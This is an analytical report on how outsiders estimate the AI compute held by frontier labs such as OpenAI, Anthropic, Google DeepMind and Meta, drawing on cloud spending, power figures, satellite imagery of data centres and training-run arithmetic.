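H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

Epoch AI uses this method to estimate how much compute Anthropic had at the end of 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. The formula requires the run rate, which is what Anthropic would have spent in a year at its pace on 31 December 2024, so neither figure can be used directly.

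If Anthropic's spending grew at a steady percentage rate over the two years, its run rate on that date was about $4 billion. Epoch AI thinks more of the growth probably came later in 2025, so it uses a median of $3.58 billion.

The price is harder to pin down. Renting an H100 for a year cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, because it signed longer contracts and made heavy use of Google's and Amazon's cheaper chips. On the other hand, its bill may have included other costs, which would raise the effective price of each chip-hour. Epoch AI settles on a median of $1.95:

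$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000, and much of that width comes from uncertainty about the price. With the same run rate, a price of $1.50 would give about 272,000 and a price of $2.50 about 163,000.

Using the wrong spending figure can distort the estimate just as much. Putting the $2.5 billion for all of 2024 into the formula gives 146,000 H100e, which is closer to Anthropic's average during the year than to its year-end total. If Epoch AI's median is right, that is 30% too low. The error is larger for companies that are growing faster.

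### From megawatts to chips

By the end of 2025, the industry was talking about computing capacity in gigawatts. The conversion is:

H100e = megawatts × H100e per megawatt

The second number depends on the type of chip. These figures come from the assumptions that Epoch AI uses for Anthropic:

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 watts | 1 | 688 |
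| Trainium2 | 871 watts | 0.66 | 754 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | 1,211 |

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other building loads. The figure for each chip includes its share of the surrounding processors, memory and networking, which is why the H100's figure is about twice the 700 watts that the chip alone draws.

Epoch AI checked the H100 figure against CoreWeave, a cloud company that has disclosed both its GPU count and its power. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, and nearly all of the GPUs were probably Hoppers. That is 1,472 watts per GPU, within 2% of the figure Epoch AI derived from Nvidia's server specifications.

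For Anthropic at the end of 2025, the power figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Since this is one company's estimate of a rival, Epoch AI allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, with a median of 1,377 megawatts. It assumes that Trainium2 chips used about 52% of the power, and that Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs used the rest at an average of 977 H100e per megawatt. The weighted average for all the chips is 865:

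1,377 megawatts × 865 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million H100e. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact share of Trainium2, but raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the median by only 15%. The estimate depends far more on total power. At 865 H100e per megawatt, 1.0 gigawatt would mean 865,000 H100e and 1.9 gigawatts would mean 1.64 million.

The type of chip matters more for a company that uses only Nvidia chips. A gigawatt of GB200s has 76% more rated compute than a gigawatt of H100s, so an outsider who is wrong about when the company switched to GB200s can greatly misestimate its compute.

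### How to find a data centre's power from outside

If nobody has disclosed or leaked a company's total power, outsiders can try to add it up one data centre at a time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database describes how its researchers get leads from news reports, company announcements and social media, then look for each site in satellite images. For example, after The New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, the researchers searched Madison County for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they had already studied Amazon's site in Indiana.

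A large AI data centre can look like a warehouse from above, but outsiders can identify it by the combination of a row of backup generators along the building, a nearby electrical substation, and rows of cooling units with fans on top. The cooling units are the most informative, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, an Epoch AI researcher said this was why they concentrated on cooling.

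The type of cooling unit, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans give a rough idea of how much heat it can remove. Epoch AI worked out the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the units must also remove heat from lights and power supplies. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

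The match at Omaha was unusually close. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can produce a much larger error. When Epoch's researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

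A site's power capacity doesn't show who uses the site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page puts the whole site at 237 megawatts of IT power and the computing equivalent of 199,000 H100 GPUs, but its identification of Google DeepMind as the user is speculative.

Permits help to check the images. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. Backup capacity used to be a fair guide to a data centre's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have backup for much less than their peak demand. Companies also need permits for gas turbines, which some AI data centres use as their main source of power. TechSpot reported that Epoch AI used turbine permits, land-use maps and images of the cooling equipment to study Prometheus, Meta's data centre in New Albany,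 Ohio. But a permit only shows what a company is allowed to build, and the company may later change its plans.

The best estimates combine several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources with figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and it chose an estimate of 147.

The number of chips at Amazon's Trainium2 campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is harder to estimate. The buildings are a type Amazon was already using for ordinary cloud computing five years earlier, according to SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence*. They cool the chips with outside air and have no large cooling units to count.

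Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* page tracks when each building got its roof and generators. Epoch AI judged that the first seven buildings were running by June 2025 because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. It estimated that the seven buildings held the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, or about 65,000 Trainium2 chips per building. In October, the head of Amazon's cloud division said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which roughly matched the estimate.

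By 23 December, four more buildings had complete generators and had been roofed for over seven months. At the same capacity per building, the 11 buildings would have 626 megawatts of IT power and 471,000 H100e, or a little over 700,000 Trainium2 chips.

Satellite images can't show whether those chips were there. If the four newer buildings were finished but still empty, the campus had only 300,000 H100e, 36% less than the estimate. Epoch AI therefore gave a wide 90% interval for the number of chips, from 500,000 to 1 million.

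Readers can misjudge how many chips a site has if they attribute a company's own figure to the wrong place. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported an announcement that Anthropic's model Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips. These were spread over three states, so someone who placed them all in Indiana would have overestimated the number of chips at the campus there by about 40%.

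Skilled estimators can also disagree about a site. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI listed the Indiana campus as the first in the world to reach a gigawatt of IT power, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. It is hard for anyone else to work out why, because SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model to companies and does not publish it (Federation of American Scientists, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*).

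Adding up known sites also misses any that outsiders haven't found. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A company that rents space in many small data centres could have far more chips than its well-known campuses hold.

### When two routes agree

OpenAI is a good test because outsiders have figures for both its power and its spending. It disclosed having 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025.

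To convert the power figures, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year were the same mix that Nvidia had been selling a few months earlier. After small corrections it uses 1,950 megawatts for the end of 2025, at an average of about 890 H100e per megawatt. For the spending figures, it estimates a run rate at the end of each year and divides by rental prices, as with Anthropic. The results, with their 90% intervals, are:

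| Date | From power | From cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The median estimates based on spending and on power differ by only 6% for the end of 2025. This is reassuring because the two conversions could go wrong for unrelated reasons. The spending estimate relies on a rental price and the power estimate on a figure for watts per chip, so an error in either number would affect only one estimate. For both estimates to be 40% too high, two separate errors would have to be about the same size and in the same direction.

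Some mistakes, however, would affect both the estimate based on OpenAI's cloud bill and the one based on its power figure. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its cloud customers, and in 2025 OpenAI didn't pay for that computing. OpenAI's cloud bill therefore leaves those chips out, and its power figure probably does too. Epoch AI thinks they could amount to as much as 25% of OpenAI's own capacity. Whether they should count as OpenAI's is debatable, but if they do, two estimates that omit them would both be too low, even if they agreed.

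The medians are also this close partly by luck. With intervals this wide, they could easily have been much further apart, and for the end of 2024 the spending estimate is 32% higher than the power estimate. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate for both years because OpenAI gave its power for the end of each year, so nobody has to guess a run rate.

The routes agree less well for Anthropic. In 2025 it spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing, but at the end of the year it had roughly three-quarters as much power, if OpenAI's memo was right. Scaling OpenAI's 1.64 million H100e by spending would give Anthropic about 680,000, which is far below the power route's estimate of 1.19 million and outside its 90% interval.

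Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity too late in the year to affect the annual bill much. It may have paid less for each unit of compute, or used chips that need more power. The two companies may also have counted their spending differently.

The evidence from Amazon's buildings favours the higher estimate. Anthropic was probably the only or main user of the 471,000 H100e in Indiana, and probably also had most or all of the roughly 200,000 at Amazon's site in Mississippi. Together these come close to 680,000, without counting the Nvidia GPUs and TPUs that Anthropic also rented.

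### What a gigawatt includes

A figure in gigawatts can refer to the chips alone, to all the computing equipment, or to the whole site with its cooling. The power of a whole site is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. For a company that uses only H100s, one gigawatt could therefore mean any of these:

| What the gigawatt includes | Number of H100s |
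|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.43 million |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | 688,000 |
| Whole site | 529,000 |

OpenAI didn't say whether its 1.9 gigawatts referred to IT power or to the power of the whole site. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on IT power and 10% on the whole site. If the figure was for the whole site, IT power was lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. This possibility widens the estimate mainly downwards, so the 90% range for OpenAI's IT power extends 26% below the median but only 17% above it.

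Epoch AI favours IT power partly because the other reading would give OpenAI just over 1 million H100e, which it finds surprisingly low. That is a fair argument, but it weakens the comparison between the power and spending estimates. If Epoch AI found 1 million surprising partly because of what OpenAI was spending, then the spending data influenced its choice of power estimate, and the two estimates were bound to agree more closely.

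A single table can also mix two definitions of power. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, a public map that uses Epoch AI's data, describes all its power figures as covering the whole site. It lists Amazon's Indiana campus at 1,037 megawatts now and 2,310 planned for 2028, an apparent increase of 123%. But Epoch AI's own page lists 1,037 megawatts as the campus's current IT power and 1,925 megawatts as its planned IT power. The 2,310 figure is 1,925 multiplied by 1.2, the factor Epoch AI normally uses to convert Amazon's IT power to whole-site power. Measured the same way at both dates, the increase is 86%.

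The map's entry for Stargate Abilene shows 824 megawatts now and 1,154 planned. The planned figure is 1.4 times the current one, and 1.4 is the factor Epoch AI usually uses for companies that aren't hyperscalers, so the 330 megawatts of planned growth may not be real growth.

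## From chips owned to chips available for frontier AI

The company that owns an AI chip is often not the one that uses it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But only two of the five frontier developers with the most compute, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, belong to one of these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and SpaceXAI mostly uses chips that its parent company owns.

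A count of chips owned therefore needs several corrections before it says much about a frontier lab:

lab's compute = (parent's chips × share running × share given to the lab) + rented chips

The part in brackets is close to zero for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it makes up the whole estimate for Google DeepMind. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from the share given to the lab.

### Labs that rent

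Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to the prospectus for its planned share sale, as reported in Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). An estimate based on Anthropic's capital spending would therefore miss nearly all of the chips it uses.

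The suppliers' accounts are of limited help. Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of much bigger totals.

Anthropic's future commitments are easy to find but hard to convert into a number of chips. By 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic says its strategy is to secure data centres early and put off larger spending on the chips to go inside them, so an analyst can't estimate the number of chips by dividing the value of the leases by the price of a chip. Current spending is a better guide to what Anthropic can use now. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

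Even current spending may become a less reliable measure of compute use. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Anthropic has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, regardless of how much compute it uses. If Anthropic needs less compute than it has paid for, its spending will overstate its use.

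A lab that rents chips also depends on the owner's priorities. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In July 2026, Microsoft executives told Business Insider that the company was so short of compute that it served its own assistant, Copilot, before its Azure cloud customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). Anthropic now plans to lease more chips directly and keep them in dedicated buildings, the first of which opened this year.

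### Chips that aren't running yet

Deployment lag is the time between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre, during which the chip is built into a server and the server is installed. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". Epoch AI found little other detailed evidence. It assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one quarter.

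Three months may not sound like much, but the number of chips is growing very fast. The world's AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If a company's stock of chips multiplies by g each year and every chip takes t years to start work, then:

share running = 1 ÷ g^t

At the world's growth rate, a three-month lag means only 74% of the chips are running. A six-week lag would give 86%, and a six-month lag would give 55%. The correction is smaller for a company that grows more slowly. If its stock doubled each year, a three-month lag would leave 84% running.

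The formula applies the same wait to every chip, but some chips start work sooner than others. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start work almost immediately. If a company in that position owned 100 chips, three times as many as a year ago, about 55 would be running. Using the average wait of eight months, the formula gives only 48, because it leaves out the newest chips that are already running.

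Lags can also lengthen across the whole industry at once. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months, even though the cloud companies had already received the servers.

Later that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that the real problem was power. He was responding to a question about Jensen Huang's claim that there would be no surplus of compute for two or three years (Techzine's *Satya Nadella*). TechRadar quoted him as saying that Microsoft had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". It lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with the power and cooling ready.

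"A bunch" could be a small part of Microsoft's stock or a large one, so the remark doesn't help much in choosing a lag. Epoch AI argues that companies may stockpile chips for a while to secure supply, but will eventually stop buying chips they can't install. So if Nvidia's sales stay healthy, the industry as a whole probably hasn't had a severe backlog for long.

In October 2026, a year after Nadella's remark, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Herrera. Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the previous quarter, less than analysts had predicted, which Hood attributed partly to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. Nadella had described a somewhat different problem, a lack of buildings for chips Microsoft already had. Hood's comments don't show whether those chips have since been plugged in.

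A chip that is plugged in may still be idle. Epoch AI counts the chips available to each lab but doesn't estimate how much they are used.

### Google: 5 million owned, 1.6 million for DeepMind

Google owns more AI compute than any other company, mostly because of its TPUs (Epoch AI). Google DeepMind shares that compute with other Google products and with cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates the lab's part as follows, for the end of 2025:

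| Quantity | Median | 90% interval | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned (H100e) | 1.23 million | 0.95–1.58 million | Sales estimates |
| TPUs owned (H100e) | 3.73 million | 3.07–4.55 million | Sales estimates |
| Total owned (H100e) | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | Calculation |
| Share running | 69% | 55–88% | Judgement about the lag |
| Google Cloud's share of compute | 50% | 45–55% | Disclosure by Google |
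| DeepMind's share of the cloud half | 35% | 20–61% | Judgement |
| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% | Judgement |
| **DeepMind's compute (H100e)** | **1.58 million** | **1.01–2.55 million** | Calculation |

(The medians come from a simulation, so they don't always add up exactly.) DeepMind's share of all the running chips is:

(0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 46%

and its compute is:

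4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Google has disclosed only the 50% share, and it isn't clear whether that means half of the electricity, the money or the computing power.

DeepMind gets part of the cloud half because Google Cloud sells DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses. To estimate how much, Epoch AI compares Google with Anthropic. Anthropic probably sold more AI to businesses than Google did in 2025, and it probably had less than 1 million H100e for all its inference. The cloud half of Google's compute was perhaps 2 million H100e, so Gemini's business customers probably used less than half of it. This estimate is reasonable if Google didn't need much more compute than Anthropic to serve the same amount of business.

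The evidence on the other half is more mixed. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind used about 40% of all Google's compute, which is hard to reconcile with Google's own disclosure. If the cloud business used 50% and DeepMind's training used 40%, only 10% would be left for search, advertising, maps, translation and consumer use of Gemini.

Google's accounts contain another clue. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which it describes as primarily shared AI research and development. The total also includes philanthropy and some legal and personnel costs. If half of it paid for compute, and Google's cost was $1 for each H100e-hour, the result would be:

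$8.38 billion ÷ ($1 × 8,760) ≈ 957,000 H100e

Epoch AI thinks Google's cost is below $1, which would make the number higher. But it also thinks that more than a million for R&D alone may be too high, and it doesn't use this calculation in its model.

Epoch AI also argues that DeepMind is Google's flagship AI lab and that Google badly wants to compete at the frontier. That's a fair reason to expect DeepMind to get a large share of Google's chips, but the 1.58 million figure is then partly based on Google's ambition, so it can't also count as evidence of it.

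Better sales data wouldn't narrow the estimate of DeepMind's compute much. With the other inputs at their medians, varying Google's total across its interval moves the estimate from 1.35 to 1.86 million H100e, while varying DeepMind's overall share from 32% to 67% moves it from about 1.1 to 2.3 million. Although Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, it still isn't clear whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more.

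The estimates can't show whether Google has been moving chips towards DeepMind, either. Epoch AI puts DeepMind at 420,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which implies that its compute nearly quadrupled over the next year. But Google disclosed no cloud share for 2024, so Epoch AI used a wider version of its 2025 range, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". Nearly all of DeepMind's estimated growth therefore comes from the estimated growth of Google's whole fleet.

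### Meta: 2.3 million owned, about 1 million for its lab

Meta has no large cloud business, but much of its compute goes to recommender systems, the AI models that choose posts and advertisements for each user. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about a fifth were AMD chips and the rest Nvidia's. It assumes that 74% were running and that Meta Superintelligence Labs had 52% of those. It then adds about 90,000 H100e that Meta may have rented:

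(2.31 million × 0.74 × 0.52) + 0.09 million ≈ 0.98 million H100e

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 996,000, with a 90% interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

The 52% figure is a judgement, with an interval of 33% to 81%, and Epoch AI itself calls it "vibe-sy". In mid-2025, podcast commentators said offhand that recommender systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the lab.

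Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, not generative AI. Its frontier lab could still have received most of the AI spending, because the core business also needs things other than AI chips. Suppose that 70% of capital spending was for AI, and that the core business received 51% of the total, including all of the 30% that was not for AI. Recommenders would then account for 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending, and the frontier lab could have had the other 70%.

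The number of rented chips is also uncertain because they may not be running until months after a deal is signed. Meta signed large cloud deals in late 2025, including one with CoreWeave worth about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, only two customers each provided more than a tenth of CoreWeave's revenue of about $2 billion, and they were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. So Meta was paying CoreWeave at an annual rate of at most $800 million. Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that none of Meta's rented capacity was running at the end of 2025.

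Meta's spending has risen a lot since then. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Meta's capital expenditure could reach $135 billion that year, up from $72 billion in 2025, and by October the upper figure was $145 billion. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but a lab can achieve that by having few researchers. The lab's share may well be above half by now, but Meta hasn't published a figure.

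### Meta's 350,000 H100s

Zuckerberg had made a much more specific promise two years earlier. On 18 January 2024, he announced that Meta would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, or about 600,000 H100e including its other chips. In the same announcement, he said Meta's long-term vision was to build "general intelligence" (Silicon Republic's *Meta focuses research efforts on 'general intelligence' AI* (2024)). It was natural to connect the two, and SiliconANGLE did so that day in its headline, *Meta plans to buy 350K Nvidia GPUs to build artificial general intelligence* (2024).

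A few weeks later, Zuckerberg told investors on an earnings call that Meta had at first built too few GPU clusters for Reels, its short-video service (Meta, 2024, transcript). He said he then decided to build enough for Reels and for "another Reels-sized AI service" that Meta expected to emerge.

Zuckerberg told the story at greater length in April, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Mark Zuckerberg*. Patel assumed that Meta had bought H100s in 2022 and asked how it had known to do so. Zuckerberg answered that Reels had started to recommend videos from accounts that people didn't follow, which raised the number of items it might show somebody from thousands to hundreds of millions. Meta didn't have the hardware to catch up with TikTok as quickly as it wanted, so he ordered enough GPUs for Reels and the news feed, and then doubled the order. When Patel asked whether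 he had known that the extra chips would be for AI, Zuckerberg said he had expected to train some kind of large model, but probably one to do with content.

Zuckerberg's story about Reels concerns earlier orders, and he didn't say that the 350,000 H100s were for Reels. That figure was the total Meta aimed to have by the end of 2024. It may have included some of the earlier chips, but Zuckerberg didn't tell Patel how many.

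Zuckerberg told Patel that the 350,000 GPUs were "the whole fleet." Meta had two clusters for training its big models, and a lot of its other computing went to Reels, Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2024) put each cluster at 24,576 GPUs in March, which together equaled 14% of the 350,000. Later that year Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, equal to 29%. The largest version of Llama 3, its main model of 2024, needed only 16,000. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 829,000 H100e at the end of the year and that its frontier AI teams had about 248,000, with a wide interval of 124,000 to 480,000.

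The headline was right that Meta wanted to build frontier models. The best evidence for this was Zuckerberg's statement that it did, followed by Meta's clusters. The figure of 350,000 GPUs added very little evidence, since a company with Meta's recommender systems might have wanted a similar number anyway.

The earlier purchase is a good example of buying chips to keep options open. An analyst who had seen the order and asked what it was for could have been told, truthfully, that the chips were for Reels and something else not yet decided. This is Zuckerberg's own account, given after the decision had turned out well, but he presents the purchase as a reaction to a mistake rather than as foresight, which makes the account somewhat easier to believe.

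### Copies of a model on someone else's cloud

There is also some disagreement about which chips count as a lab's own when a cloud company sells access to the lab's models. For example, businesses can get Claude from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic, and they can get OpenAI's models from Microsoft.

The two labs treat this differently in their accounts. Anthropic pays for the computing, counts all the revenue as its own and records the cloud company's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the computing and counted only its 20% share of the revenue. In early 2026, OpenAI estimated that its own method would reduce Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion by about $8 billion.

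Epoch AI follows each company's practice, so its estimate for OpenAI probably excludes these chips, and it doesn't try to remove them from its estimate for Anthropic. It thinks they made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners a $360 million share of revenue that year, which suggests that sales through them totaled roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. The share of compute is smaller because Anthropic used most of its compute for research and training.

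Epoch AI's published figures give Anthropic 68% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but only Anthropic's total includes hosted copies. Subtracting 10% from Anthropic's total to exclude them lowers its share of OpenAI's compute to about 62%. Adding 25% to OpenAI's total instead, the high estimate for its copies at Microsoft, lowers it to about 55%.

These chips run the lab's models and earn it money, which is a reason to count them. But the lab may not control them, in which case it can't move them from serving customers to research. When estimating what a lab could train next, this reason to exclude them seems much stronger. An estimate of how widely people use the lab's models should include them. The revenue argument for counting them has also weakened for OpenAI, which since April 2026 has received no share of the revenue from the copies that Microsoft hosts.

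### How much of the world's compute the leading labs use

In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the five leading labs had probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its more detailed estimates from September lead to the same conclusion:

| Lab | H100e at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
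| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million |
| **Total** | **6.15 million** |

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by then. With a lag of one quarter between sale and use, about 16 million were running, and the five labs had 38% of them. With a lag of two quarters, only about 12 million were running. Google and Meta would also have had fewer working chips, which lowers the labs' total to about 5.7 million, or 47%. The copies that cloud companies host could add up to five percentage points. The labs therefore probably had less than half of the running chips, though in the worst case they might just have passed half.

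The rest of the compute went to many different users. Epoch AI's likely candidates include smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely available models, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. The frontier labs therefore do not necessarily get many more chips in a year of record chip sales.

A lab's compute can also grow faster than the industry's for a while if the lab takes a larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, which would give them about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Much of the remaining compute is already under long-term contract to others, so gaining share could be difficult and expensive.

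Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a video item from Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). He expects the two companies to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and his forecast assumes that new chips will do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If he is right, the older chips that other companies own will soon matter much less, and global chip sales will become a better guide to what these two labs can use.

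## From available chips to training runs and forecasts

An estimate of the chips a lab can use becomes the size of a training run with one multiplication:

training FLOP = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × seconds

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that the run achieves. In practice it is well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. A cluster with every chip switched on can still have a utilisation of 30%.

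Take 100,000 H100s training with 16-bit numbers, at a rated 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second each, with 40% utilisation for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds):

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10^26 (*Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*). This cluster would pass the first threshold on its third day and the second after about a month. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips for the whole run would cost $432 million.

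The answer moves a lot with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Training FLOP | Compared with the example |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 chips | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.4× |
| 165 days | 5.6 × 10^26 | 1.8× |
| 15% utilisation | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.4× |
| 35% utilisation | 2.7 × 10^26 | 0.9× |
| 8-bit numbers, same utilisation | 6.2 × 10^26 | 2× |

These are realistic changes. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI estimates a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and a run of 90 to 165 days. Even with satellite images of the Microsoft site in Arizona where the training probably took place, its compute estimate at 40% utilisation ranges from 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The two utilisation figures come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which assumes 15–35% for most kinds of training on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese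 market with slower links between chips.

Combining the lowest values of these three inputs and then the highest gives answers that differ by a factor of 11. That exaggerates the uncertainty, because each input has only a 10% chance of being below its range and a 10% chance of being above it. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three are below their ranges is one in a thousand.

### Chips that can work together

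The formula treats the chips as a single machine. If all of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 had trained one model for 90 days, at the same utilisation as above, the run would have reached 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP. But those chips were spread across many data centres. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the Texas site, which Epoch AI expects to hold OpenAI's largest cluster, at 255,000 H100e at that date, or 15% of the total. A run confined to Abilene would have reached about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

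Total chip counts may be becoming a worse guide to the size of the largest single machine. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, the performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. The world's total capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022. The periods differ, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips.

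A lab can try to spread a training run over several sites. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) thought OpenAI's chips, which came from at least three suppliers, were probably not connected well enough for a run much larger than its main cluster of about 100,000 H100s could handle, but he expected OpenAI to attempt training across two or three data centres. The better multi-site training works, the more of a company's chips should be included in the formula.

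Even when a cluster is well connected, a company may not use all of it for a single training run. Meta built its cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s (Epoch AI).

### Research or customers

Labs use many of their chips to serve users. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. In a separate analysis of the company's costs, Epoch AI assumes 40% for inference. These figures imply that R&D's share was roughly 50–60%.

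For some companies, the split is available in dollars. Epoch AI compiled the figures for OpenAI from press reports, and Epoch AI compiled the others from press reports and the documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they sold shares to the public:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
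| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic's inference figure is calculated from The Information's report of a 40% gross margin on revenue of $4.5 billion, which leaves $2.7 billion as the cost of serving customers. The two Anthropic figures add up to exactly the $6.8 billion the company reportedly spent on cloud computing that year. This match gives the figures only limited support, because all the numbers come from the same publication.

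The companies with the fewest customers for their size devote the highest shares of their compute to R&D. A company's share can also change quickly. An analyst who applied OpenAI's 2024 R&D share to its 2025 compute would have overestimated its R&D compute by up to 50%.

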